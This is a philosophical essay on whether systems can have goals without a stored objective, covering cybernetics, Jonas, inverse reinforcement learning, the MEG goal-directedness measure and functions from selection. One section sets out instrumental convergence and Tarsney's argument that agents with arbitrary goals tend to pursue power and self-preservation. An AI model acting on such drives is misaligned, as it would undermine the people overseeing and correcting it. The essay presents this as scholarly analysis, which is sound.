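Which of two robots is better can depend on how often each goal comes up. Suppose one robot scores 0.9 on sorting fruit and 0.1 on stacking blocks, while another scores 0.6 on both. If the two tasks are equally common, the second robot is better, by 0.6 to 0.5. If nine requests in ten are for sorting fruit, the first is better, by 0.82 to 0.6. The robots choose what to practise each day, but judging whether they practised the right things requires an assumption about what people will ask for.

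Baldassarre and colleagues point out that developers have mostly trained such robots in simple laboratory settings, where there is little to learn and the robot's skills are likely to match what a user later wants. In a real home the possibilities are nearly unlimited. A robot driven by surprise may spend its time on useless things, search through a handbag, break something fragile or enter a room that is off limits. They propose giving the robot an internal version of what its designers and users want, which they call a "desire", and letting it find suitable goals in each new setting. The desire "fruit sorted into different containers" might become bananas in a basket in one kitchen and apples in a pot in another. They formalise and illustrate this scheme but don't test whether robots learn better with it.

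### Taking ends from what is useful for anything

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things are useful for so many final goals that agents with very different aims will pursue them. A full tank, for example, helps the delivery van whether the planner is looking for the fewest miles, the least time or the most left turns. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed examples including self-preservation, resources and information. A system might therefore do without a given objective in another way, by taking these widely useful things as its ends.

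A blogger called Roko proposed something close to this in 2008, under the name "universal instrumental values". Roko's idea was roughly that we should adopt as our ultimate ends whatever a large majority of possible agents would pursue as means. Roko thought this was more objective than the usual lists of happiness, health and truth, because it doesn't start from what humans happen to like.

Yudkowsky replied on 22 August 2008 that nearly every agent finds it useful to travel, so someone who followed Roko's rule would drive around with no destination. Roko had proposed creativity, not driving, as an ultimate end, and Yudkowsky suspected that he was quietly choosing the means that already appealed to him as a human. There is also no action that all possible minds would take, because for any button there could be a mind whose only aim is not to press it. To say what *most* minds would do, one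 first has to decide how much weight to give each possible mind.

His main objection was to the step from "most agents pursue this" to "we should value it for its own sake". That argument persuaded Roko, but it would not persuade an agent that wanted only paperclips. *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks* summarises the reply as saying that anyone who considers changing their morals does so using the standards they already have. Roko later conceded most of this, and agreed that finding universality attractive is itself a preference. So Roko's proposal doesn't remove the objective either. It replaces a list of ends with a rule for choosing ends, and that rule depends on someone caring about universality.

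On a view associated with the philosopher Nick Land, selection can take the place of a given objective. When systems compete without limit, on this view, those that gain resources and intelligence last, so the difference between means and ends eventually disappears. This may describe which systems would survive, but it still sorts them by the standard of persistence and gives nobody a reason to adopt that standard.

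Recent formal work clarifies what agents with unknown goals have in common. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utility function we know almost nothing about. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent favours, and that we can't rule out any pattern of utilities in advance. He sets aside agents that give every outcome the same utility, because they have, in effect, no final goals. Like the planner with the line of zeros, such an agent would place no value on a full tank.

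Tarsney treats power as the range of gambles over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option allows every gamble that a second allows, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. With some idealisation, this argument applies to survival, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. It also applies to free information, which the agent can always ignore.

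The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also show that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. But he concedes that real options are seldom so clear-cut, since most choices open some possibilities and close others.

In such cases there may be no general answer, as an example with four outcomes shows. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the rest with 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 against 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 against 1/3.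 Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goal. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of random agents in all such cases, unless we assume more about how their goals arise.

This is also a problem for Roko's proposal, because a system that pursued whatever is useful for most goals would often have to choose between options like these two, and it couldn't do so without assuming which goals are common. Tarsney thinks the convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any final goal would make such power attractive, provided the agent has one.

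### Optimising with no stored objective

In every case so far, some part of the system computes a score, even if the score is only for novelty or surprise. The definition in Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) doesn't require a score. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* mentions this account as one way to make precise the intuition that optimising means pushing the world from many states into a few.

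A marble in a bowl qualifies as an optimising system. Wherever someone releases it, it comes to rest at the bottom, and if they nudge it, it rolls back. Neither the marble nor the bowl contains a representation of the bottom or compares one position with another. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a push sends it into a slightly different orbit, where it stays. The bottle cap, the doubtful case from earlier, doesn't qualify either. It keeps water in, but it doesn't tend to bring spilled water back.

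Flint's definition applies to the whole physical system, so using it doesn't require identifying which part is the optimiser or which part holds the goal. A house under construction and its builders together form an optimising system, since the builders will repair a wall that a storm knocks down. The marble has no plans, unlike the builders, but each system recovers from disturbances and returns to its own narrow set of results.

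Nobody gave the marble an objective, and it has none in the sense that the planner does. But anyone who calls the marble and bowl an optimising system still divides positions into the target and the rest, and can also rank them by height. *Order-theoretic optimization* describes optimisation in general as movement up an ordering of states, and allows that one could call this a "preference" ordering, though for the marble that would only be a way of speaking. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that there is some risk of circularity if we derive the ordering from what a system usually does and then use it to measure how well the system performs.

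Flint's definition reduces that risk by requiring the target set to be much smaller than the set of starting points. An observer can check this by moving the marble and letting go. On a level table, the marble stays wherever the observer puts it, so the set of resting places is as large as the set of starting points.

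## Can purpose be defined by behaviour alone?

An observer can apply Flint's test to the marble without looking inside it or asking what anybody wants from it. Much earlier, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose in a similar way in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They proposed judging whether a machine, an animal or a person is acting with a purpose by the same standard, based on what it does and how it responds to events around it.

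The idea came out of war work by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, who had tried to build a device to aim anti-aircraft guns. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) describes how Wiener wanted it to predict a pilot's position from his zigzagging flight. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, applied the same thinking to living bodies. The three men's paper became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

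### A torpedo, a clock and a roulette wheel

Rosenblueth and colleagues count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. The marble's behaviour is passive because its energy comes from whoever lifted it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a "definite correlation", in space or time, with some other object or event.

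On this definition a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, because its movements lead towards contact with a ship. A roulette wheel is not, because its makers designed it to favour no result. A clock is less obvious, because somebody made it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way. But Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that its movement "strives" towards any specific final condition, so it serves a purpose without having one. They treat a gun similarly, because it works the same way whether someone aims it at a target or fires it at random.

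Rosenblueth and colleagues argue from human action that purpose is more than an interpretation. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses that purpose, and the movements follow without separate commands to the muscles. They call the purpose of such an act a physiological fact. This is plausible, but we know it partly from having decided to drink things ourselves, and a method limited to inputs and outputs can't use that experience. They admit that their definition of purpose is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keep the concept because they find it useful.

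"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is more exact about "teleological" behaviour, which it defines as purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Signals from the goal correct the behaviour's course on the way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast to be corrected. A cat chasing a mouse keeps correcting its course, and it runs towards where the mouse will be.

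Feedback doesn't guarantee success. Suppose a torpedo is 8 metres off its line and each correction removes half of the remaining error. The error falls to 4 metres, then 2, then 1. But if each correction is 2.5 times the error, the torpedo swings to 12 metres off on the other side, then 18 metres back on the first side, then 27. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this overcorrection with the movements of patients with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient clearly meant to drink, but an observer who looked only at the result would have to conclude that the goal was to spill the water.

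The feedback definition also suggests testing for purpose by moving the supposed goal. If the ship changes course, the torpedo turns to follow it, but a shell already fired does not. Langosco and colleagues used a similar test when they moved the coin to find out what goal their game-playing agent was pursuing.

### Taylor's objections and Jonas's clock

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly every step. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a still object would "behave" if the things around it moved, since it would be changing relative to them. He also noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues never defined "correlation", and took them to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading the word excludes very little, because even a stopped clock stands in a definite relation to the shelf under it. Taylor also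 doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in the same issue of the journal, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. One of their examples, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human or a set of mechanical sensors and controls. But they begin by stating that the car's purpose is clear, and Taylor's complaint was that behaviour alone doesn't make it clear. In his own account, purpose required a desire for some future state and a belief about how to bring it about, though neither had to be conscious.

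In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the clock example undermines the definition of purpose in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". A clock has a final condition, because it eventually runs down and stops. If reaching a final condition is enough for purpose, the clock "strives" to run down, and every other process that ends is purposeful too. The definition would then no longer distinguish the clock from the torpedo.

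Requiring the process to withstand disturbance doesn't exclude the clock, which will still end up stopped whether someone winds it fully or halfway, or holds its hands still for a minute. Moving the goal is a better test. An observer can move the ship and watch the torpedo follow, but nothing the observer moves would make the clock seek a different stopping point. A defender of the 1943 paper could therefore drop the broader definition and keep only the feedback one, but would then have to say that a striking snake has no purpose. Even then, the observer has to suspect that the ship is the goal before thinking of moving it.

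As *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) explains, Jonas held that cybernetics had failed as a naturalistic theory of purpose, and that the evidence for real purposes lies in experience. He did not want a better definition of purpose in terms of behaviour.

### Every policy is optimal for something

Jonas's objection has a mathematical counterpart. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer from a policy the reward or utility function the agent is pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that this problem always has a useless solution. If every outcome has the same utility, every policy is optimal, just as every route was optimal when the planner's scoring line gave only zeros.

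Excluding constant utility functions isn't enough, because an observer can still assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, which is how the brick came to maximise an objective. The observer might then require utilities to depend on results in the world rather than on the agent's own movements. This rules out the function used for the brick, but the observer must then decide which results to include.

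Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that there is a further difficulty, because an agent's behaviour depends on how well it chooses as well as on what it wants. Write *R* for its reward function and *p* for its planner, meaning whatever turns rewards into actions. The policy that we observe is π = *p*(*R*). Now define a second planner *q* that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

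*q*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

so an agent that wants the opposite and chooses in the opposite way behaves identically. A mouse that always runs away from cheese fits at least three descriptions:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid cheese | Always takes the best option | Runs away |
| To get cheese | Always takes the worst option | Runs away |
| Nothing in particular | Runs away whatever it wants | Runs away |

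Watching for longer doesn't help, because all three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the unwanted descriptions are about as simple as any that fit, since a few extra lines of code can turn one into another. They concluded that an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and can't get these from behaviour.

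The same problem arises with people. If a van driver leaves the quickest road every Thursday, she may have misread the map or she may like the view. We can ask her, but her answer is also behaviour, and we can use it only if we assume that she generally knows what she wants and tells the truth. We normally assume this, and are often right.

It also limits what the experiment with the ship can show. Moving the ship shows that the torpedo's course depends on where the ship is, but it doesn't rule out that the torpedo's goal is to miss and that it keeps failing. We dismiss that possibility because we know who builds torpedoes and why. This is close to Taylor's suspicion that we rely on human purposes when we say which goal a machine has.

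### When it pays to assume a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to treat a thing as having a goal, rather than what goal it really has. In what he called the intentional stance, we assume that something has beliefs and desires, work out what it ought to do given them, and predict that it will do it. We could instead predict its behaviour from its physical make-up or its design. Someone playing against a chess program usually can't trace its circuits or follow its code, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

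This gives Dennett a reason to exclude bricks. His own example was a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay where it is. The description predicts correctly, but we learn nothing from it that we didn't already expect of heavy furniture. When we assume that the chess program has a goal, we learn a great deal that we couldn't easily have found out otherwise.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system's MEG is higher the better we can predict its behaviour, compared with blind guessing, by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function.

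Their first example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves towards or away from it. The utility function under test gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.

The first step is to say how a mouse with this utility function would behave. It need not be a perfect mouse, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a mouse could achieve. For each one, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. Entropy measures randomness, and choosing the maximum keeps the model from assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. In this example the model is

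P(towards) = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β),

where β represents how strongly the utility function governs the mouse's choice. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β rises it goes to the cheese more and more reliably.

The second step is to find the β that best predicts the actual mouse's behaviour. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best value is β = ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2), because e^β is then 2 and e^−β is ½, so the predicted probability of going to the cheese is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8.

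The last step scores this prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The result is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Blind guessing gives each direction a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. For other mice the same calculation gives:

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
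| Always | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | ln 2 | 0.19 |
| Half the time, at random | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | −ln 2 | 0.19 |
| Never | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly at first. A mouse that finds the cheese 60% of the time scores only 0.02, because assuming that it wants cheese predicts its choices hardly better than guessing. The highest possible score depends on the number of options. One choice between two directions allows at most ln 2, or 0.69, while ten such choices allow up to 6.9.

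In the last row, a mouse that never goes near the cheese scores as high as one that always does, because β can be negative. The set of achievable utilities includes those below chance, and the model for the lowest of them predicts with certainty that the mouse will move away. MacDermott and colleagues accept this counterintuitive result because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident, and a mouse that avoids cheese every time is plainly responding to it. They note that one could multiply the score by −1 whenever the mouse does worse than chance.

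Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also arises here. An agent that wants cheese but chooses badly would make the same movements as one that dislikes cheese and chooses well, so MEG gives both utility functions the same score. Adding the minus sign would distinguish the rows of the table, but only because we had decided to interpret avoidance as dislike rather than incompetence.

### What goes into the model

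The score also depends on which results the modeller records. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time. Assuming that it wants cheese predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss, so it scores 0 for cheese. If the modeller records where the mouse ends up and tests a utility function that favours the left side, the same mouse scores 0.69, because the model now includes the side it always chooses, which makes its behaviour perfectly predictable.

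At the extreme, a modeller could count the system's own actions as results. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every policy without randomness would then get the highest possible score, as the brick does. They avoid this by leaving actions out of the results. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output text is uninformative.

The modeller also has to list the options. If the only option for Jonas's clock is to keep ticking, its score is ln 1, which is 0. But if the modeller adds standing still as an option, a clock that always ticks scores 0.69 for the goal of having its spring run down by Friday. The clock never had the second option, but the formula includes no check for this.

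Dennett's lectern example suggests that the problem is MEG's baseline. Dennett asked whether assuming a goal tells us more than we could already predict, whereas MEG measures how much it improves on blind guessing. Anyone who has seen a clock can predict that it will tick, so assuming a goal adds nothing. MacDermott and colleagues mention earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others that is closer to Dennett's test, because it compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is just a device.

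When nobody knows what goal a system might have, MacDermott and colleagues try many utility functions and keep the highest score. They tested this version of their measure, and the version for a known goal, in a simulated 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff and the wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell towards 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the known goal fell, even though each agent was optimal, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of an aim. The highest score across many utility functions stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one the researchers had optimised it for.

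These results make sense if MEG measures evidence of a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading it. They warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal, since researchers may not have recorded the right variable. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of their environment.

### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

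In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard test these weaknesses with variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so a mouse that badly wants cheese and one that is wandering about can behave in exactly the same way, and no strategy is better than any other. They argue that this makes the definition too permissive, since any agent would count as goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence.

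MacDermott and colleagues answer this with a proof that a system scores 0 for goal-directedness towards any utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so the result shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed there. Both are right about the arithmetic. The example shows that, without cheese in the grid, the score can't distinguish a mouse that has no interest in cheese from one that has no opportunity to show its interest.

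The 1943 definition has the same difficulty because it defines a goal as a relation to another object. A torpedo fired into an empty sea has no ship to reach, but it may search the water just as it would if one were there.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that whether the mouse can be said to affect the outcome depends on how we describe the outcome. If we record only that the mouse ends up in the black hole, MEG is 0 whatever it does, because every option has the same utility. If we also record the side from which it falls in, the same mouse can score 0.69 for falling in from the left if it always goes left.

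Their most damaging question is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or only to possess it. We can separate some of these goals by experiment, such as by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella, but each experiment leaves further descriptions that fit equally well. If all the cheese the mouse has ever encountered was yellow, "get cheese" and "get something yellow" will both score 0.69.

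MEG can't separate means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the second as for the first. A mouse that can relieve its hunger only by reaching the cheese will therefore score at least as high for reaching the cheese as for relieving its hunger. They consider this an advantage because evidence of long-term goals should appear in a system's short-term behaviour.

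Suppose a second mouse is competing for the cheese, and the first sees it set off in the wrong direction. The second mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the first has to work out how the second reasons, including what it expects the first to do. MEG treats the rest of the world as following fixed probabilities, which is reasonable for a piece of cheese but not for a rival. Methods from game theory can handle two mice, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable.

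Looking inside a system may not reveal its purpose either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that one goal can take so many internal forms that there is no common pattern to find, but acknowledge that the classifiers they used may have missed one.

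### Can a relative measure be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard think Dennett's position implies that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) similarly read him as denying that there is any observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett would have resisted part of this. In his essay "True Believers", he held that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, although we can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance. Even though we choose whether to adopt the stance, we don't decide whether its predictions come true.

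Dennett seems to be right here. Once the modeller has fixed the options, the results and the utility function, anyone who does the arithmetic will get the same score for a given mouse. If one mouse scores 0 and another 0.69, the difference comes from the mice, because the model is the same for both. So Rajcic and Søgaard go too far if they mean that we can learn nothing about the system itself from the score.

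Speed is also relative without being subjective, but physicists have a rule for converting a walking passenger's speed relative to a train into their speed relative to the ground. No such rule converts a mouse's score for cheese into its score for yellow things. There is also more than one way to calculate a score. Xu and Rivera instead measure how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly drawn reward function than from drawing a policy at random. The result depends on which reward functions are in the draw, and they favour functions that reward only a few states. Two researchers could therefore disagree about how goal-directed a system is without either having made a mistake.

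An observer can establish, then, that behaviour depends on a certain result to a certain degree, given a list of alternatives. This is often enough. A sailor who sees a torpedo turn when his ship turns doesn't have to decide whether its purpose is to hit this ship or to hit anything with an engine. The difference matters when conditions change, for example if he switches the engine off.

Even an agreed score would not settle whose goal it is. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and that the cybernetic account did not make clear how a knife's purpose differs from an animal's. The torpedo would get the same high score for hitting the ship whether the goal belonged to it or only to the navy that fired it. The score therefore could not show whether Jonas was right that a machine can miss only our goal and never its own.

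## Does having a purpose require that outcomes matter to the one who has it?

Rosenblueth and colleagues compared a torpedo that overcorrects its course with a patient whose hand shakes so badly that he spills the water he is lifting to his mouth. Jonas thought the comparison left out the most important fact about the patient, which is that he wants to drink and so misses his own goal when he fails. A torpedo that swings past the ship misses only the goal of the people who fired it.

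If Jonas is right, nothing has a purpose of its own unless some outcome matters to it. But an outcome can matter because of a need, a feeling or a judgement. A late frost is bad for a tomato plant, though the plant presumably feels nothing. Toothache is bad for someone largely because of how it feels. A man may judge that a flu jab is good for him while dreading it. The claim that purpose requires something to matter could refer to any of these, and the arguments for each are different.

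### The pilot in the torpedo

In *Naturalized Teleology*, Carl Sachs recounts Jonas's example of a torpedo with a human pilot inside. The purpose of hitting the ship belongs to the pilot, who uses the torpedo to carry it out. If a regulator connecting the sensors to the rudder replaced her, the torpedo might follow exactly the same course. But Jonas saw no reason to attribute the purpose to the regulator, which is one more mechanical part, or to the torpedo as a whole.

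In the second half of his 1953 paper, he argued that the machine lacks a concern that connects sensing to movement. A feedback device has parts that sense and parts that move, with signals between them, but an animal senses food and moves towards it out of a need to eat. It has this need because a living body continually replaces its own material and dies if it stops, whereas a torpedo remains a torpedo while it sits idle in a warehouse.

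Jonas did not think physics could detect this difference. An observer who knew every physical law but had no body would see particles coming and going but have no reason to treat an organism as a single thing with interests. We recognise needs in a lion or a starfish because we have needs ourselves.

The story of the pilot makes it hard to believe that feedback alone creates a purpose. But the only purpose in the story was the pilot's, so it isn't evidence about a machine that has needs. Sachs accepts Jonas's objection to cybernetics but rejects his view that science has no room for purposes. He relies on the organisational approach, a theory of life developed by Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others. On this theory, an organism takes in matter and energy from outside, and the structures that direct their flow maintain one another. For example, the heart pumps blood that feeds the walls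 of the blood vessels, and the vessels carry blood that feeds the heart. A torpedo's sonar affects what its rudder does, but neither builds or repairs the other.

A biologist can check for this arrangement without consulting her own experience. But if the arrangement is enough for purpose, oaks and bacteria have purposes too, even though, as far as anyone knows, they have no feelings. The theory therefore supports Jonas's distinction between organisms and torpedoes, but bases it on need alone.

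### Heylighen on the origin of values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, builds a theory of value on the same foundation and applies it to language models. He defines values as criteria that consistently favour some options over others. A river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself, but a thirsty animal looks for a water hole and a plant grows deeper roots. They do this because natural selection has eliminated the organisms that didn't. Heylighen thinks all value began with the distinction between what helps an organism to go on producing itself, which is good for it, and what hinders this, which is bad.

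Organisms have evolved mechanisms that steer them away from harm before it kills them. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these mechanisms vicarious selectors because they stand in for selection by death. For example, an animal that spits out bitter berries avoids most poisons. Selectors that evolved later detect danger earlier. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and the sight of a thorn bush lets it avoid the pain. According to Heylighen, organisms never add these signals up into a single score. Humans can also compare imagined futures and choose one as a goal, an ability Heylighen calls autotely, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

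Heylighen calls language models "allotelic", because any goals they form serve a goal that a user has given them. A model doesn't produce its own components, and nothing it does keeps it running. If the power failed in a data centre, the program would stop until people restored the supply. Training does give a model preferences between answers, but Heylighen calls these "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". He also concludes that language models don't have feelings. In his view, to feel something is to experience it as good or bad for one's own life, and a prompt can't help or threaten a system that has no life to maintain.

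This is a plausible history of how values arose on Earth, but it is less clear that they couldn't arise in another way. Heylighen's argument combines self-maintenance with natural selection, and the two don't always favour the same behaviour. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but selection can favour stinging because it protects the colony. If selection is enough to give a creature goals, machine learning might be enough too, and Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection.

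Heylighen answers that AI developers and users select systems for being useful to people, not for surviving on their own. But shepherds bred sheepdogs to be useful too, and a sheepdog's keenness to round up sheep is still its own. Heylighen could reply that the dog also gets hungry and feels pain. The relevant difference between the dog and an AI system would then be the dog's needs or feelings, rather than what it was selected for.

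The argument from need also depends on how engineers happen to build machines. A robot vacuum cleaner that is low on charge stops cleaning and drives back to its dock, so it does act to restore its energy supply. It falls far short of an organism, because somebody programmed it to do this and it can't make itself a new battery. But Heylighen's account of need doesn't rule out a machine that replaces its own worn parts and has to keep doing so.

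### Seeing the goal as good

Many philosophers have connected purpose to judgement instead. According to the doctrine of the guise of the good, anyone who wants something or acts intentionally sees some good in it. A review of Sergio Tenenbaum's *Appearances of the Good* traces the doctrine from Socrates to Kant and says that supporters and opponents each regard the other side's view as the orthodoxy. If the doctrine applied to every goal, only things with a view of what is good could have goals, and the route planner would have none.

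Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, explains the doctrine's appeal with the example of a man who looks at his watch. We can explain his action by saying that he wanted to know the time and believed that looking would tell him, or by saying that he had a reason, something that counted in favour of looking. It isn't obvious how these explanations fit together, because the thought "I know the time" doesn't in itself recommend looking at a watch rather than ignoring it. Donald Davidson suggested that the natural way to express a want is as a judgement of value. If the man's want amounts to "it is desirable that I know the time", then the want and his belief together recommend looking, and the want that moves him is also his reason.

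Velleman objects that young children want things long before they have the idea that something is worth wanting. Adults presumably teach them that idea by disciplining wants the children already have. A defender could reply that wanting something means regarding it as good, just as believing something means regarding it as true, and that a child can regard something as good without having the thought "this is good".

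Velleman compares belief with fantasy to ask whether wanting something means judging it to be good. Someone who daydreams about winning the lottery also pictures it as true for the moment, but she isn't judging that she has won. A belief is a judgement because people regulate their beliefs by evidence, with the aim of getting the truth right. Wanting would be a judgement of value only if people regulated it with the aim of getting the good right, and Velleman sees no sign that they do. People can't want something that they think is impossible or that they already have, though they can wish for the impossible and be glad of what they have. He concludes that desire aims at what is attainable, and that wanting something doesn't mean judging it good, just as daydreaming about something doesn't mean judging it true.

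He wanted an account of action that allows for people who are silly, disaffected or satanic. Michael Stocker had already argued in 1979 that people can also judge something good without desiring it, as a depressed person may.

These objections also make the doctrine hard to use against machines. If seeing something as good requires judging its worth, infants have no goals. If it requires only treating a result as something to bring about, a planner that searches for short routes and discards blocked ones arguably does that too. The doctrine's defenders need a requirement between these two that infants meet and planners don't.

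Caring is one candidate. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Stephen Butterfill distinguishes people who act for reasons, and can care whether their actions are reasonable, from simpler agents, which care only about the outcome. The simpler agents still act sensibly, but nature is responsible for that. An infant reaching for a biscuit seems to fit this description. Caring about a biscuit doesn't require a theory of value, but it does seem to require a need or a feeling, so this candidate leads back to Jonas.

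### Who is bound to take the means

Most philosophers agree that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. A woman who intends to catch the 8.15 train and has to leave home by eight is irrational if she reads the paper until ten past. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks where this requirement gets its authority. She argues that philosophers who derive it from desire can't explain how it guides us, and that those who treat it as a truth of reason can't explain how it motivates us. In her view, its authority comes from the agent's autonomy, and people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also ends they are required to have.

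An unwelcome urge shows why she might think so. Suppose the woman, now on her train, feels like throwing a noisy passenger's phone out of the window. She would have to open the window to do it, but reason doesn't require her to open it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that a desire alone doesn't create a requirement to satisfy it. But he thinks that people can commit themselves to an end without endorsing it. A man who starts smoking again against his better judgement still makes a mistake if he buys cigarettes and forgets the matches.

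Stephen Finlay goes further in *Against All Reason* and denies that reason contains any such requirement. A genuine norm must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow but that they can also break, and he argues that no version of this requirement meets both conditions. For example, if every passing urge counts as an end, we can't reasonably expect people to take the means to all their ends. But if something counts as a person's end only when they are taking the means to it, they can't break the requirement. Finlay instead derives each requirement from the particular desire.

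Even if Korsgaard is right about when someone is at fault for not taking the means to their end, something may have a goal without being open to that kind of criticism. A cat waiting at the wrong mousehole has a goal and a poor plan, but it would be strange to call it irrational. If only those who can be irrational have purposes, the cat has no more purpose than the route planner. Jonas could not accept that result, because he wanted to distinguish animals from machines.

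### Purposes from a history of selection

The best argument that a thing can have a purpose without anything mattering to it starts with the heart. A heart is for pumping blood, and one that can't pump is defective, although nothing matters to a heart. In 1973, Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them.

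Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats Christopher Boorse's counterexample to Wright's account of function. A gas hose leaks, and the fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it. The leak persists because of what it does to people, but poisoning them is not its function. Ruth Millikan's stricter 1984 account requires a history of copying. Earlier hearts, for example, pumped blood, and this helped to produce later ones. Her account excludes the leak because it was not copied from earlier leaks.

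On this kind of account, the standard of success comes from the past, and nobody has to care about that standard. Oddly, this means that if a perfect replica of a living person formed by chance in a swamp, its heart would have no function, because the replica would have no history. Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. But the replica might well be thirsty and walk off to find water. Anyone who thinks that it would then have a goal has a reason to doubt that goals depend on history.

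Butlin argues that some computer programs have goals and others don't, depending on how they learned. He distinguishes goals from functions, since a heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything. He thinks AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures, has only a function. During training, it received the correct label after each answer, and its answers didn't affect which picture came next. He thinks DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari games, does have goals. It received only the screen and the score, its moves changed what it saw next, and a move that earned nothing might be necessary for a high score later.

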